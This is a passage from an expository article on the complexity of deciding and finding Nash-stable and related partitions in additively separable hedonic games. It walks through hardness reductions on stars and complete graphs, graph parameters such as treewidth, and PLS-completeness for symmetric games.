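# The Complexity of Finding Stable Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games on Graphs

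## What is an additively separable hedonic game on a graph, and when is a partition stable?

An additively separable hedonic game is a mathematical model of how a set of players splits into groups. Each player gives every other player a number, which is positive if she wants that player's company, negative if she would rather avoid them, and zero if she does not care. Her utility in a group is the sum of the numbers she gives to its other members. An outcome is a partition, which puts every player in exactly one group, or coalition. A partition is stable if no player, or no set of players, would do better by going elsewhere. Game theorists study which partitions are stable, and computer scientists study how long it takes to find one or establish that none exists. For additively separable games this often takes very long, and much of the research looks for conditions under which it can be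 done faster.

"Hedonic" means that a player cares only about who is in her own coalition. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) lists research teams, coalition governments, clusters in social networks and the sharing of tasks among wireless devices among the situations that researchers have modelled this way. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a teacher who divides undergraduates into coursework groups and wants the groups to last, because every switch means more administration.

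The idea of a hedonic game goes back to Drèze and Greenberg's *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980), which studied economies where a person's utility depends both on what she consumes and on the coalition she belongs to. Bogomolnaia and Jackson introduced additively separable games in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002), and steady work on hedonic games dates from around that time.

### The model and its graph

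Take a set of n players and write v_a(b) for the value that player a gives to player b. If a belongs to coalition C, her utility there is

u_a(C) = the sum of v_a(b) over all members b of C other than a.

Player a prefers coalition C to coalition D exactly when u_a(C) > u_a(D). If she is alone, there are no other members' values to add, so u_a({a}) = 0. She therefore prefers a coalition to being alone exactly when it gives her positive utility. Stability depends only on how players rank coalitions, so doubling all of a's values would not change which partitions are stable.

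Additivity restricts which preferences a game can represent. In Aziz and Savani's running example, players 1, 2 and 3 all like pairs best and would rather be alone than in a group of three. No choice of values can produce these preferences. Player 1 prefers {1,2} to being alone, so she must give player 2 a positive value, and by the same reasoning she must give player 3 a positive value. The sum of the two values is then positive, so she would have to prefer the group of three to being alone. For a similar reason, the model cannot represent complementary skills, where a player wants b and c together but neither of them separately.

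Additive separability makes a game short to describe. Each of n players belongs to 2^(n−1) possible coalitions, so with 30 players, a full ranking for one player has 2^29, or 536,870,912, entries. An additively separable game needs only 29 numbers per player, or 870 in all. A short description matters because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. If the input were exponentially long in the number of players, an algorithm could take exponential time in that number and still count as fast.

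The preference graph has one vertex for each player and an arc from a to b, with weight v_a(b), whenever that value is not zero. Some researchers use a complete graph, which includes the arcs of weight zero. *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (Hanaka and Lampis, 2022) leaves them out, which is better for studying complexity because a game among people who mostly do not know each other then has few arcs. The underlying graph ignores the directions of the arcs, so a and b are neighbours in it if at least one of them gives the other a non-zero value. In a symmetric game, v_a(b) = v_b(a) for every two players, so a single undirected edge can represent both values.

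The shape of this graph matters for practical as well as mathematical reasons. Hanaka, Kiya and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs*, observe that some of the standard hardness proofs use complete weighted graphs, in which everybody has an opinion about everybody else. Real social networks are sparse and often somewhat tree-like, so a proof about complete graphs leaves open whether the games people would want to solve are hard.

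### Notions of stability

Let π be a partition of the players, and write π(a) for the coalition that contains player a. A player may leave her coalition to join another coalition of π or to be alone. She moves if this immediately raises her utility while everyone else stays put. The partition is Nash stable (NS) if no player has such a move. This means that every player a satisfies u_a(π(a)) ≥ 0, where 0 is her utility when alone, and u_a(π(a)) ≥ u_a(C ∪ {a}) for every other coalition C of π.

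Nash stability gives the other players no say, which makes it a demanding requirement. The usual way to relax it is to let some of them veto a move that would harm them:

- A partition is individually stable (IS) if no player can gain by a move that harms no member of the coalition she joins.
- It is contractually Nash stable (CNS) if no player can gain by a move that harms no member of the coalition she leaves.
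- It is contractually individually stable (CIS) if no player can gain by a move that harms no member of either coalition.

In an additively separable game, these vetoes can be read off the graph because whether b objects to a move by a depends only on v_b(a). Player a's arrival harms b exactly when v_b(a) is negative, and a's departure harms b exactly when v_b(a) is positive.

Individual rationality (IR) is a less demanding condition. It requires that every player do at least as well as she would alone, so nobody has negative utility. Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* that IR is trivial to satisfy when coalitions are unrestricted, because the partition into singletons always satisfies it.

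A set S of players is a blocking coalition if every member of S would be strictly better off in S than in her current coalition, and a partition is core stable if it has no blocking coalition. The members of S leave their current coalitions and form a new one with nobody else in it, whereas a player moving alone can also join an existing coalition, even if its members object. The strict core is a stronger version, in which S blocks if at least one member gains and no member loses.

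Most of the implications among these notions hold because a veto only rules out moves, so a partition that is stable without the veto is still stable with it. Hence every NS partition is both IS and CNS, and every partition that is IS or CNS is also CIS. Every IS partition is also IR, because a player who leaves to be alone joins an empty coalition, where nobody can object. A CNS partition need not be IR, because companions who value a player can stop her from leaving even if she would rather be alone.

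A core stable partition is always IR, since a player with negative utility forms a blocking coalition by herself. Core stability implies none of the other single-player notions. For example, let a give b the value +1 and let b give a the value 0. When both are alone, the partition is core stable, because b would gain nothing from the pair and so will not help to block. Yet a can join b without harming anyone, so the partition is not even CIS. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, show that every partition in the strict core is both core stable and IS. It is IS because if a could gain by moving to C without loss to the members of C, then C ∪ {a} would be a group in which one member gains and none loses, which the strict core rules out.

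Nash stability does not imply core stability either. Let x and y value each other at 2 and z at −1, and let z value both of them at 0. In the coalition of all three, x and y each have utility 1. Neither wants to be alone, and z is indifferent, so the partition is Nash stable. It is not core stable, because x and y would each have utility 2 if they left together. In some hedonic games, no partition is both Nash stable and core stable. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, gives a five-player example (not an additively separable one) in which players care only about the size of their coalition and like pairs best. Any two members of a coalition of three or more will break away, so a core stable partition has only pairs and singletons. With five players, at least one is alone and wants to join another coalition, so the partition is not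 Nash stable.

### A chase between two players

A two-player game is enough to separate most of these notions. Suppose a values b at +1 and b values a at −1. The only partitions are the singletons {a},{b} and the pair {a,b}.

Neither partition is Nash stable. If a and b are alone, a can raise a's utility from 0 to 1 by joining b. If they are together, b can raise b's utility from −1 to 0 by leaving, and a then follows b again. In *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Bullinger (2022) calls this a run-and-chase situation and notes that it occurs in most classes of hedonic games.

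If some players can veto moves, a and b reach a stable partition, and which one depends on who holds the veto. If the members of the coalition being joined can veto, b keeps a out and the partition into singletons is stable. If the members of the coalition being left can veto, a keeps b from leaving and the pair is stable, even though b would rather be alone.

| Notion | Singletons {a},{b} | Pair {a,b} |
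|---|---|---|
| NS | no: a joins b | no: b leaves |
| IS | yes: b vetoes the arrival of a | no: b leaves, and nobody can object |
| CNS | no: a leaves an otherwise empty coalition | yes: a vetoes the departure of b |
| CIS | yes | yes |
| IR | yes | no: b has utility −1 |
| Core stable | yes: b will not join a block | no: b blocks alone |

The table also shows that IS and CNS are independent, since each partition satisfies one and fails the other. Both partitions are CIS, and Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, report that CIS is the only one of the four single-player notions that some partition satisfies in every game. A game with no Nash-stable partition, like this one, must have both positive and negative values. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, note that without negative values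 the coalition of all players is Nash stable, and without positive values the partition into singletons is.

Now suppose we add a player c. Player a values c at +2, c is indifferent to both other players, and b is indifferent to c. The partition {a,c},{b} is Nash stable. Player a has utility 2 and would get only 1 by joining b, b would drop from 0 to −1 by joining the other two, and c has utility 0 in any coalition. The other four partitions are not stable, because either b is with a and does better by leaving, or a can improve by joining another player. The larger game therefore has exactly one Nash-stable partition, while the smaller one had none.

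Whether a Nash stable partition exists depends on how much a values c. If the value is +1 or more, a has no reason to leave c for b. If it is strictly between −1 and +1, no partition is Nash stable. If it is −1 or below, a different partition, {a},{b,c}, becomes stable, because a still wants to be with b but would have to join c as well. Many hardness proofs use small games of this sort. A researcher places unstable subgames like this one inside a larger game, and arranges the rest so that outside players can stabilize all of them at once only if a given instance of a hard problem has a solution.

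### What "hard" means

Checking every partition is practical only in very small games. Ten players can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. The sensible standard for a good algorithm is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length.

A partition can be checked for Nash stability quickly, by going through the arcs once to add up each player's value for each coalition and then comparing the totals. The class NP consists of the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, so deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is in NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Bullinger and others prove results about hedonic games using an NP-complete problem called Exact Cover by 3-Sets.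 Its input is a collection of triples, and the question is whether some of them cover every element exactly once. For example, given {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the triples {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} cover all six elements exactly once. No known algorithm is fast on all large inputs.

Some stability problems fall under complexity classes other than NP. A symmetric game always has a Nash-stable partition, so the difficulty lies in finding one, and the relevant class is PLS, which covers local search problems. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, recall that even testing whether a given partition is core stable is hard, and that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP.

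Some NP-hard problems are hard only because the numbers in them can be enormous. One is Partition, where the task is to split a list of positive integers into two parts with the same sum. For example, 3, 5, 6 and 4 add up to 18, so each part must add up to 9. We can find such a part by going through the numbers and listing every sum we can reach. After the 3, the sums are 0 and 3. After the 5, they are 0, 3, 5 and 8, and adding the 6 to 3 then gives 9. The list never has more entries than the total plus one, so this method is fast when the numbers are small. It is impractical for hundred-digit numbers, which are short to write down but allow about 10^100 different sums. Its running time is called pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their length. Because Partition has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, it is only weakly NP-hard.

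The problem 3-Partition looks similar. The task is to divide 3n integers into n triples with the same sum. For example, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 can be divided into 1 + 5 + 6 and 2 + 3 + 7. 3-Partition is strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even when all the numbers are small, and it has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless every problem in NP is easy. In a hedonic game the numbers are the players' values, and W is the largest absolute value. The distinction matters because a hardness proof that needs values with hundreds of digits has little bearing on a game in which people rate each other from −10 to 10.

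Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of both the input length and a second number k, the parameter, which is ideally small. A standard example is the vertex cover problem, which asks whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that touches every edge. An algorithm can build such a set by repeatedly picking an edge with neither end in the set so far. One of the two ends must be added, so the algorithm tries both. After k choices an attempt has either worked or failed, so there are at most 2^k attempts, and each takes polynomial time. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but the polynomial does not depend on k.

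A clique is a set of k people who all know each other. Checking every set of k people finds one in polynomial time for each fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. Problems with such an algorithm are in XP. With 1,000 vertices and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten vertices to check, whereas the vertex-cover method makes at most 1,024 attempts. Clique is the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem, and researchers believe that such problems are not FPT. Colouring a graph so that neighbours get different colours is NP-hard even with three colours, so with the number of colours as the parameter, it is not even in XP unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

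The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) lets us state more precisely how fast f(k) must grow. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a given list, such as "x or y or not z", is satisfied. Trying every choice takes about 2^n rounds. The ETH is the assumption that, for some constant c > 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time c^n. Hanaka and Lampis mostly use a slightly weaker form, that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n, such as √n.

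The ETH rules out some algorithms that NP-hardness alone does not. Suppose a polynomial-time procedure turns each 3-SAT formula with n variables into a game whose graph has parameter k at most 5n, and the game has a stable partition exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that decided such games in time 2^(√k) would then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(√(5n)), up to a polynomial factor, contradicting the ETH.

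### Measures of a graph

The most important parameters for hedonic games describe the underlying graph. The maximum degree Δ is the largest number of neighbours any player has. It bounds how many coalitions in a partition a player needs to consider, since a coalition with none of her neighbours is worth the same to her as being alone. The vertex cover number is the size of the smallest set of players that includes at least one endpoint of every edge.

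Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. A tree decomposition of a graph is a tree whose nodes are sets of the graph's vertices, called bags. Every vertex must appear in some bag, the two ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must form a connected subtree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth t of the graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. Subtracting one gives every tree with at least one edge a treewidth of 1.

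Take six players whose underlying graph is a square a, b, c, d with one further player attached to b and another attached to c:

```
f – b – a                        {a, b, d}
    |   |                            |
    c – d               {b, f} – {b, c, d} – {c, e}
    |
    e
```

The tree decomposition on the right has four bags. The edges a–b and a–d lie in {a,b,d}, the edges b–c and c–d lie in {b,c,d}, and the remaining two edges have a bag each. Player b appears in three bags, which are connected through the middle one. The largest bags have three members, so the width is 2. No decomposition has a smaller width, because only graphs without cycles have treewidth 1 or less, and this graph contains a square. Players b and d share bags although they are not neighbours, because together they separate a from the rest of the graph.

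A path decomposition is a tree decomposition whose tree is a path, and the pathwidth p is the smallest width among these. For the six players, the bags can be arranged in the order {b,f}, {a,b,d}, {b,c,d}, {c,e}, so the pathwidth is 2 as well. In any graph, the treewidth is at most the pathwidth, and the pathwidth is at most the vertex cover number. The maximum degree can be larger or smaller than all three, as a few simple graphs show.

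| Graph | Δ | Treewidth | Pathwidth | Vertex cover number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 100 leaves | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path on 100 vertices | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Three paths of two edges that share one end | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Square grid, 10 by 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Complete graph on 100 vertices | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

A graph can have low treewidth and a high maximum degree, or the reverse. A star has treewidth 1, but the player at its centre can have any number of neighbours. In a square grid, each player has at most four neighbours, but the treewidth grows with the grid's side length.

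Small treewidth helps because a bag separates the graph. Removing b, c and d from the six-player example leaves no edges between a, e and f. An algorithm can therefore use dynamic programming, working through the tree from the leaves towards a root. It solves the part of the game behind each bag and stores only the information about that part that affects the rest of the graph. Hanaka and colleagues use a standard form of decomposition that makes the steps very small. It starts from empty leaves, and each later step adds one vertex to the bag, accounts for one edge, drops one vertex, or joins two branches with identical bags. To pass from {b,f} to {b,c,d}, for instance, the algorithm drops f and then adds c and d one at a time. Any tree decomposition can be converted to this form in linear time without increasing its width.

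How much the algorithm must store depends on the problem. It must at least record how the members of the current bag divide into coalitions, which they can do in 5 ways for three players, 203 for six and 115,975 for ten. Nash stability requires more. When the algorithm drops f, it must keep a record of what f contributes to b's utility, either in b's own coalition or in one that b might prefer to join. The coalition of f may also contain e, at the far side of the graph, because a coalition need not be connected. A player with many neighbours can have many coalitions she might prefer to join, and her total value for each can be as large as the individual values allow.

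## How hard is it to decide whether a Nash-stable partition exists?

Deciding whether an additively separable hedonic game has a Nash-stable partition is NP-complete, even when the underlying graph is a star. Showing that the problem is in NP is easy, because we can check a proposed partition by adding up the players' values. Sung and Dimitrov (2008), in *Computational Complexity in Additive Hedonic Games*, check a partition in about n³ steps by computing a separate sum for each player and each coalition she could join, but a single pass through all the values takes only about n² steps. Nobody knows a kind of proof that would let us verify as quickly that a game has no stable partition.

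Finding a stable partition is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. Suppose an algorithm quickly found a stable partition whenever one existed. We could run it for its guaranteed time and check its output. If the output was not a stable partition, the game would have none. In his dissertation, *Link Building* (2009), Olsen asks whether a real system can find an equilibrium that a computer cannot find efficiently. The question matters mainly when there are many players, because hardness results are about how running time grows with the size of the game, and ten people may well settle into stable groups without trouble.

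### The first hardness results

The earliest result is for games represented differently. Ballester (2004), in *NP-completeness in hedonic games*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a hedonic game has a Nash-stable partition, and likewise for individual and core stability. Some of the hard cases are games in which players care only about the size of their coalition. Ballester allowed arbitrary preferences, so the input has to list them explicitly. Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, describe a format in which each player lists coalitions from best to worst, stopping at the coalition containing only herself. These lists are short if players find few coalitions acceptable, but otherwise they can be exponentially long.

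This left the additive case open. Additive values can represent only some preferences, so there might have been a fast algorithm for additively separable games that didn't work on Ballester's hard examples. In *Nash Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Community Structures*, Olsen (2009) proved that the problem remains NP-complete for additively separable games, a result first published in 2007. But according to Sung and Dimitrov, the proof was a reduction from Partition. Partition is only weakly NP-hard, so there could still have been a fast algorithm for games with small values.

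Sung and Dimitrov closed this gap with a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets in which every value lies between −42 and 16. Each element of the exact-cover problem becomes two players, a chaser and a runner, and each triple becomes one player. The values are as follows:

- A chaser gives 16 to her own runner, 13 to the player for any triple that contains her element, and 2 to any other chaser whose element shares a triple with hers.
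- The player for a triple gives 1 to each of the three chasers whose elements are in it.
- Every other value is −42.

A runner wants to be alone, so a chaser who joins her runner starts the two-player chase. A chaser will do this unless her coalition gives her more than 16. She gets 13 + 2 + 2 = 17 if she is with the player for one of her triples and both other chasers from that triple, but only 15 if one of those chasers is missing. In a coalition of chasers alone she gets at most 12, because Sung and Dimitrov use a version of Exact Cover, still NP-complete, in which no element is in more than three triples. A stable partition must therefore put every chaser in a complete coalition for one of her triples. Coalitions do not overlap, so these triples cover every element exactly once.

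Conversely, an exact cover gives a stable partition. For example, the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6} give a game with 15 players. In the stable partition, the players for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} each form a coalition with their three chasers, while the six runners and the player for {3,4,5} are each alone.

The underlying graph of this game is complete, so the proof does not settle the sparse case.

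### A hardness proof on a star

Hanaka and Lampis showed that the problem is strongly NP-hard on stars, where one player is at the centre and the others have no opinion about each other. By their account, Dominik Peters had proved in 2016 that the problem is hard on stars when players describe their preferences by logical rules, such as a bonus if b is present and c is not, but had left the additive case open. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) also contains a hardness result for additively separable games on stars, but in that model the graph restricts who can communicate rather than who has an opinion about whom.

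The reduction is from 3-Partition, which asks whether 3m positive integers with sum mT can be split into m triples that each add up to T. We may assume that every number lies strictly between T/4 and T/2, so that only sets of three can add up to T. If this does not hold, adding T to every number and changing the target to 4T ensures it without changing the answer.

The game has 4m + 2 players. There is a number player for each of the 3m integers, a set B of m further players, a "stalker" s, and a helper s'. These are the only values that are not zero:

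| Who gives the value | To whom | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | each player in B | 2T |
| s | the number player for x | −x |
| s | s' | T |
| s' | s | 1 |
| each number player and each player in B | s | −1 |

Every arc starts or ends at s, so the underlying graph is a star with s at its centre. Player s likes the players in B and dislikes the number players. All of them want to avoid her, and they do not care about one another. The helper gives s a utility of T, so she stays with the helper unless another coalition is worth more than T to her.

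**If the numbers can form the triples, the game has a stable partition.** One such partition puts s with s' and each triple of number players with a different member of B. Then s has utility T. Joining any other coalition would also give her T (2T from its member of B and −T from its three number players), and being alone would give her 0, so she has no reason to move. The helper s' has utility 1 and would have 0 anywhere else. The remaining players have utility 0, and moving would either leave it at 0 or, if they joined s, lower it to −1.

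**If the game has a stable partition, the numbers can form the triples.** The helper s' must be with s, since otherwise s' would gain 1 by joining s. No number player or member of B can be with s, because that player would have utility −1 and leave. So {s,s'} is a coalition, and s has utility T. Stability then requires that s would get at most T by joining any other coalition.

Let C₁, ..., C_k be the coalitions that contain at least one member of B. There are only m such players, so k ≤ m. Write w(C) for the sum of the numbers in coalition C. Adding up what these k coalitions are worth to s gives

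2mT − (w(C₁) + ... + w(C_k)) ≤ kT ≤ mT.

The numbers add up to mT, so the left-hand side is at least 2mT − mT = mT. It is also at most mT, so every inequality here must be an equality. It follows that k = m, so each of these coalitions has exactly one member of B. It also follows that the numbers in them add up to mT, so these coalitions contain every number player. Lastly, each coalition is worth exactly T to s, so 2T − w(C) = T and therefore w(C) = T. Every number lies between T/4 and T/2, so each coalition contains exactly three number players, which gives the required triples.

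### The proof with six numbers

Suppose T = 100 and the numbers are 30, 33, 37, 30, 34 and 36, which add up to 200. Then m = 2 and the game has ten players: six number players, b₁ and b₂ in B, s, and s'. The stalker values b₁ and b₂ at 200 each and the helper at 100. If s and s' are together, whether s stays depends on how the other eight players are arranged.

| The other coalitions | Worth to s | Does s stay? |
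|---|---|---|
| {b₁, 30, 33, 37}, {b₂, 30, 34, 36} | 100 and 100 | yes |
| {b₁, 30, 33, 34}, {b₂, 30, 36, 37} | 103 and 97 | no |
| {b₁, 36, 37}, {b₂, 30, 30, 33, 34} | 127 and 73 | no |
| {b₁, 33, 37}, {b₂, 30, 34, 36}, {30} | 130, 100 and −30 | no |
| {b₁, b₂, and all six number players} | 200 | no |

In the second row, the triples add up to 97 and 103. The coalition with the smaller sum gives s a utility of 200 − 97 = 103, so she leaves the helper to join it. Its four original members now each have utility −1 and want to leave her. The helper's utility has dropped from 1 to 0, so it wants to follow her. If b₁ leaves first, s is left with three number players and a utility of −97, so she moves again.

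The first row gives a stable partition of this game, but the players may not reach it by moving one at a time. The number players are equally happy in any coalition without s, so they have no incentive to form the right triples.

If we change the numbers to 30, 30, 30, 36, 37 and 37, the total is still 200, but no three add up to 100; the closest sums are 97 and 103. By the proof above, the new game has no stable partition. We can confirm this by hand because there are only a few ways to split six numbers, but the number of ways grows exponentially with m.

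### What the star rules out

A star is a tree, so it is planar and bipartite, and its treewidth, pathwidth and vertex cover number are all 1. None of these properties alone makes the problem easy. An XP algorithm parameterized by treewidth would run in polynomial time on stars and would therefore solve 3-Partition in polynomial time. No such algorithm exists unless P = NP, and the same is true for pathwidth and vertex cover number.

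The problem stays NP-hard on stars even when all values are bounded by a polynomial in m. The largest value in the game is 2T, and 3-Partition is NP-hard even when T has such a bound. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm for stars would therefore imply P = NP.

On a star, the problem is hard only if the values can grow with the number of players. If all values are whole numbers from −10 to 10, the centre has at most 21 different values for the other players, and an algorithm only needs to track how many players of each kind it still has to place. This takes polynomial time, although the exponent is large. On more complicated graphs, the problem can be hard even with fixed values. Sung and Dimitrov's game, whose graph is complete, needs no value above 42 in absolute value.

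In the star, the degree of s is still large, and so is the number of coalitions she might want to join. Suppose we keep only two players in B and allow any list of positive integers with total 2T. The game then has a stable partition exactly when the list can be split into two parts that each sum to T, which is the Partition problem. If the numbers are small, an algorithm can solve this by listing the sums it can reach. With m players in B, the same method has to track m sums at once, and the number of combinations can grow like T^m.

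The proof also depends on allowing coalitions whose members are all indifferent to one another. If every coalition had to be connected in the graph, any player outside s's coalition would be alone, and the number players could not offset the attraction of the players in B.

### Games without a stable partition as building blocks

Both proofs use the two-player chase, but they stop it in different ways. Sung and Dimitrov give every element its own chase and stop each one by offering the chaser a coalition it prefers. Hanaka and Lampis use a single stalker, who could start a chase with any member of B. She stays where she is only if the number players in each member's coalition repel her enough.

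A third way to stop a chase is to protect the player being chased. Peters and Elkind do this in a reduction from a version of 3-SAT in which each variable x appears exactly twice as "x" and exactly twice as "not x". Each appearance becomes a player. Each variable also has a stalker, who likes only one player, called main, and main wants to avoid her. If main is alone, the stalker joins and main leaves. If main has a partner, the stalker stays away, because she dislikes the partner more than she likes main.

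So main needs a partner, which can only be the first "x" or the first "not x". This choice sets the truth value of the variable. Suppose main is with the first "not x", which stands for x being true. That player would rather be with another player, neg, and would join neg if neg were alone. Neg must therefore have a partner too, and the only one left is the second "not x". Both "not x" players now have partners, while the two "x" players are free to join the players who represent clauses.

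One player represents each clause, and the three players for its literals like her more than anyone else, so one of them would join her if she were alone. In a stable partition, she must therefore have one of them as a partner. Only players for true literals are free to join her, so every clause contains a true literal. Conversely, Peters and Elkind turn any satisfying assignment into a stable partition made up of pairs and players on their own.

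Each player in this game gives a positive value to at most three others, compared with up to 11 in Sung and Dimitrov's reductions. Limiting each player to a few friends therefore does not make the problem easy. The players still give large negative values to everyone else, so the underlying graph is complete even though the graph of positive values is sparse.

The two-player chase cannot serve as a building block if players can veto arrivals, because the runner would keep the chaser out. For this case, Sung and Dimitrov use a five-player game from Bogomolnaia and Jackson. The players sit in a ring, and each values the next player at 2, the previous one at 1 and the other two at −4 each. Nobody accepts a coalition with someone she dislikes, since her two neighbours together are worth only 3 to her. Every coalition is therefore a single player or a pair of neighbours, and because five is odd,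 at least one player is alone. The player before her in the ring has at most 1 and would get 2 by joining her. The lone player would not veto this move, because it raises her own utility from 0 to 1, so allowing vetoes does not make the partition stable.

A sixth player can stabilize the ring. If she and the first player value each other at 1, and she and the other four value each other at −4, then it is stable to pair her with the first player, the second with the third, and the fourth with the fifth. The fifth player would still like to be with the first, but not enough to outweigh the −4 she assigns to the sixth. Peters and Elkind use a ring of nine players in the same way.

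These proofs depend little on utilities being sums. Peters and Elkind show that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete for any class of games with a short description in which players can rank pairs freely and dislike coalitions with too many enemies. The result holds under precise conditions on how many enemies count as too many. It covers games in which a player's utility is the average of her values for the members of her coalition, and games in which she judges a coalition by its worst member.

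Both the chase and the ring need players who value each other differently. In the chase, one player values the other positively, while the other values the first negatively. In the ring, each player likes the next player more than the previous one. If neighbours in the ring valued each other equally, those values would have to increase at every step, which is impossible because the ring leads back to the first pair.

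## What changes when any two players value each other equally?

Symmetric games always have a Nash-stable partition, so the only task is to find one. Players who keep making improving moves will always reach one, but it can take exponentially many moves.

### Why the moves must end

Let w(a,b) be the value that a and b give each other, and let the potential Φ(π) be the sum of w(a,b) over all pairs of players who share a coalition in π. The potential is half the players' total utility, because the total counts each pair's value twice, once for each member.

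Suppose player a leaves coalition C for coalition D, which may be empty. Only pairs that include a are affected. Her pairs with the other members of C stop counting towards Φ, and her pairs with the members of D start counting. The change in Φ is therefore

(sum of w(a,d) over all d in D) − (sum of w(a,c) over all other c in C),

which is her new utility minus her old one. The potential rises by exactly the mover's gain.

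Since players move only when they gain, Φ rises with every move and no partition can occur twice. The number of partitions is finite, so the moves must eventually stop at one where nobody wants to move. Bogomolnaia and Jackson observed this in 2002. It holds no matter who moves first or which improving move a player picks.

Take three players with w(a,b) = 3, w(b,c) = 2 and w(a,c) = −4, and start with everybody alone.

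| Partition | Utilities of a, b, c | Φ | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a},{b},{c} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | c joins b and gains 2 |
| {a},{b,c} | 0, 2, 2 | 2 | b joins a and gains 1 |
| {a,b},{c} | 3, 3, 0 | 3 | none |

The second move reduces c's utility from 2 to 0 but raises a's by 3, so the total still goes up. Player c would like to follow b, but she would then also share a coalition with a, and her utility would be 2 − 4 = −2.

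This argument fails without symmetry. In the two-player chase, a gains 1 by joining b, while b loses 1. Total utility stays at zero, so the game can alternate between the same two partitions forever.

A partition with the highest possible Φ must be Nash stable, since any improving move would raise Φ above its maximum. But a Nash stable partition need not maximize Φ. Let w(a,b) = w(c,d) = 2, w(a,c) = w(b,d) = 3 and w(a,d) = w(b,c) = −3. In the partition {a,b},{c,d}, everyone has utility 2 and would get 3 − 3 = 0 by joining the other pair, so the partition is stable with Φ = 4. The partition {a,c},{b,d} has Φ = 6, but two players would have to swap places to reach it, and neither would gain by moving first.

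### How many moves it can take

Suppose the weights are whole numbers, the graph has m edges, and W is the largest absolute weight. Then Φ is at most mW, and every move raises it by at least 1. Starting from singletons, where Φ = 0, the players therefore make at most mW moves. With 5,000 edges and weights from −10 to 10, that is at most 50,000 moves, and finding each move takes at most one pass through the edges.

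So the process takes polynomial time whenever W is at most a polynomial in the number of players. Without symmetry, deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete even for weights of that size.

The bound is of little use when the weights are long numbers, since a twenty-digit weight allows around 10^20 moves. The bound alone doesn't show whether a game can actually take that many moves, or whether a faster algorithm could find a stable partition directly.

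### Local search and the class PLS

The second question belongs to the theory of PLS (polynomial local search). In a PLS problem, every candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbouring solutions, and the task is to find a local optimum, meaning a solution with no better neighbour. There must be polynomial-time procedures to produce a starting solution, compute the value of any solution, and find a better neighbour or report that there is none.

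Symmetric hedonic games fit this description. The solutions are partitions, two partitions are neighbours if a single player's move turns one into the other, and the value of a partition is Φ. The local optima are exactly the Nash-stable partitions.

A PLS-reduction from problem A to problem B turns any instance of A into an instance of B, and turns any local optimum of the new instance back into a local optimum of the original, both in polynomial time. A PLS problem is PLS-complete if every problem in PLS reduces to it.

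This is a different claim from NP-hardness. As Gairing and Savani (2015) recall in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, a PLS problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard, because then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Suppose we could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time given a machine that finds Nash-stable partitions of symmetric games. For any formula with no solution, the list of partitions the machine returned would then be a short proof of that fact, because anyone could check that each partition is stable and rerun the rest of the computation. Few researchers expect every unsatisfiable formula to have a short proof.

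PLS-completeness is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P = NP, every PLS problem is easy, but they might all be easy even if P ≠ NP. PLS-complete problems are thought to be hard because nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, including the problem of finding an equilibrium in a congestion game, where players choose among shared resources, such as roads, whose delays depend on how many players use them. Gairing and Savani add that such an algorithm would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time, which is another long-standing open problem.

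### Forcing exactly two coalitions

Gairing and Savani proved that finding a Nash-stable partition of a symmetric game is PLS-complete. They reduce from party affiliation games, which are also played on weighted graphs, but each player must join one of two parties. A player's utility is the sum of her edge weights to the others in her party, and an outcome is stable if nobody prefers the other party. When all weights are negative, finding a stable outcome is the local version of Max-Cut, which asks for a division of the vertices into two sides such that moving a single vertex cannot increase the weight of the edges between the sides. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that this local problem is PLS-complete.

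If no player values another positively, the hedonic game on the same graph is trivial, because leaving every player alone is stable. The party affiliation game is hard because it allows only two parties, so the reduction has to stop players from forming a third coalition.

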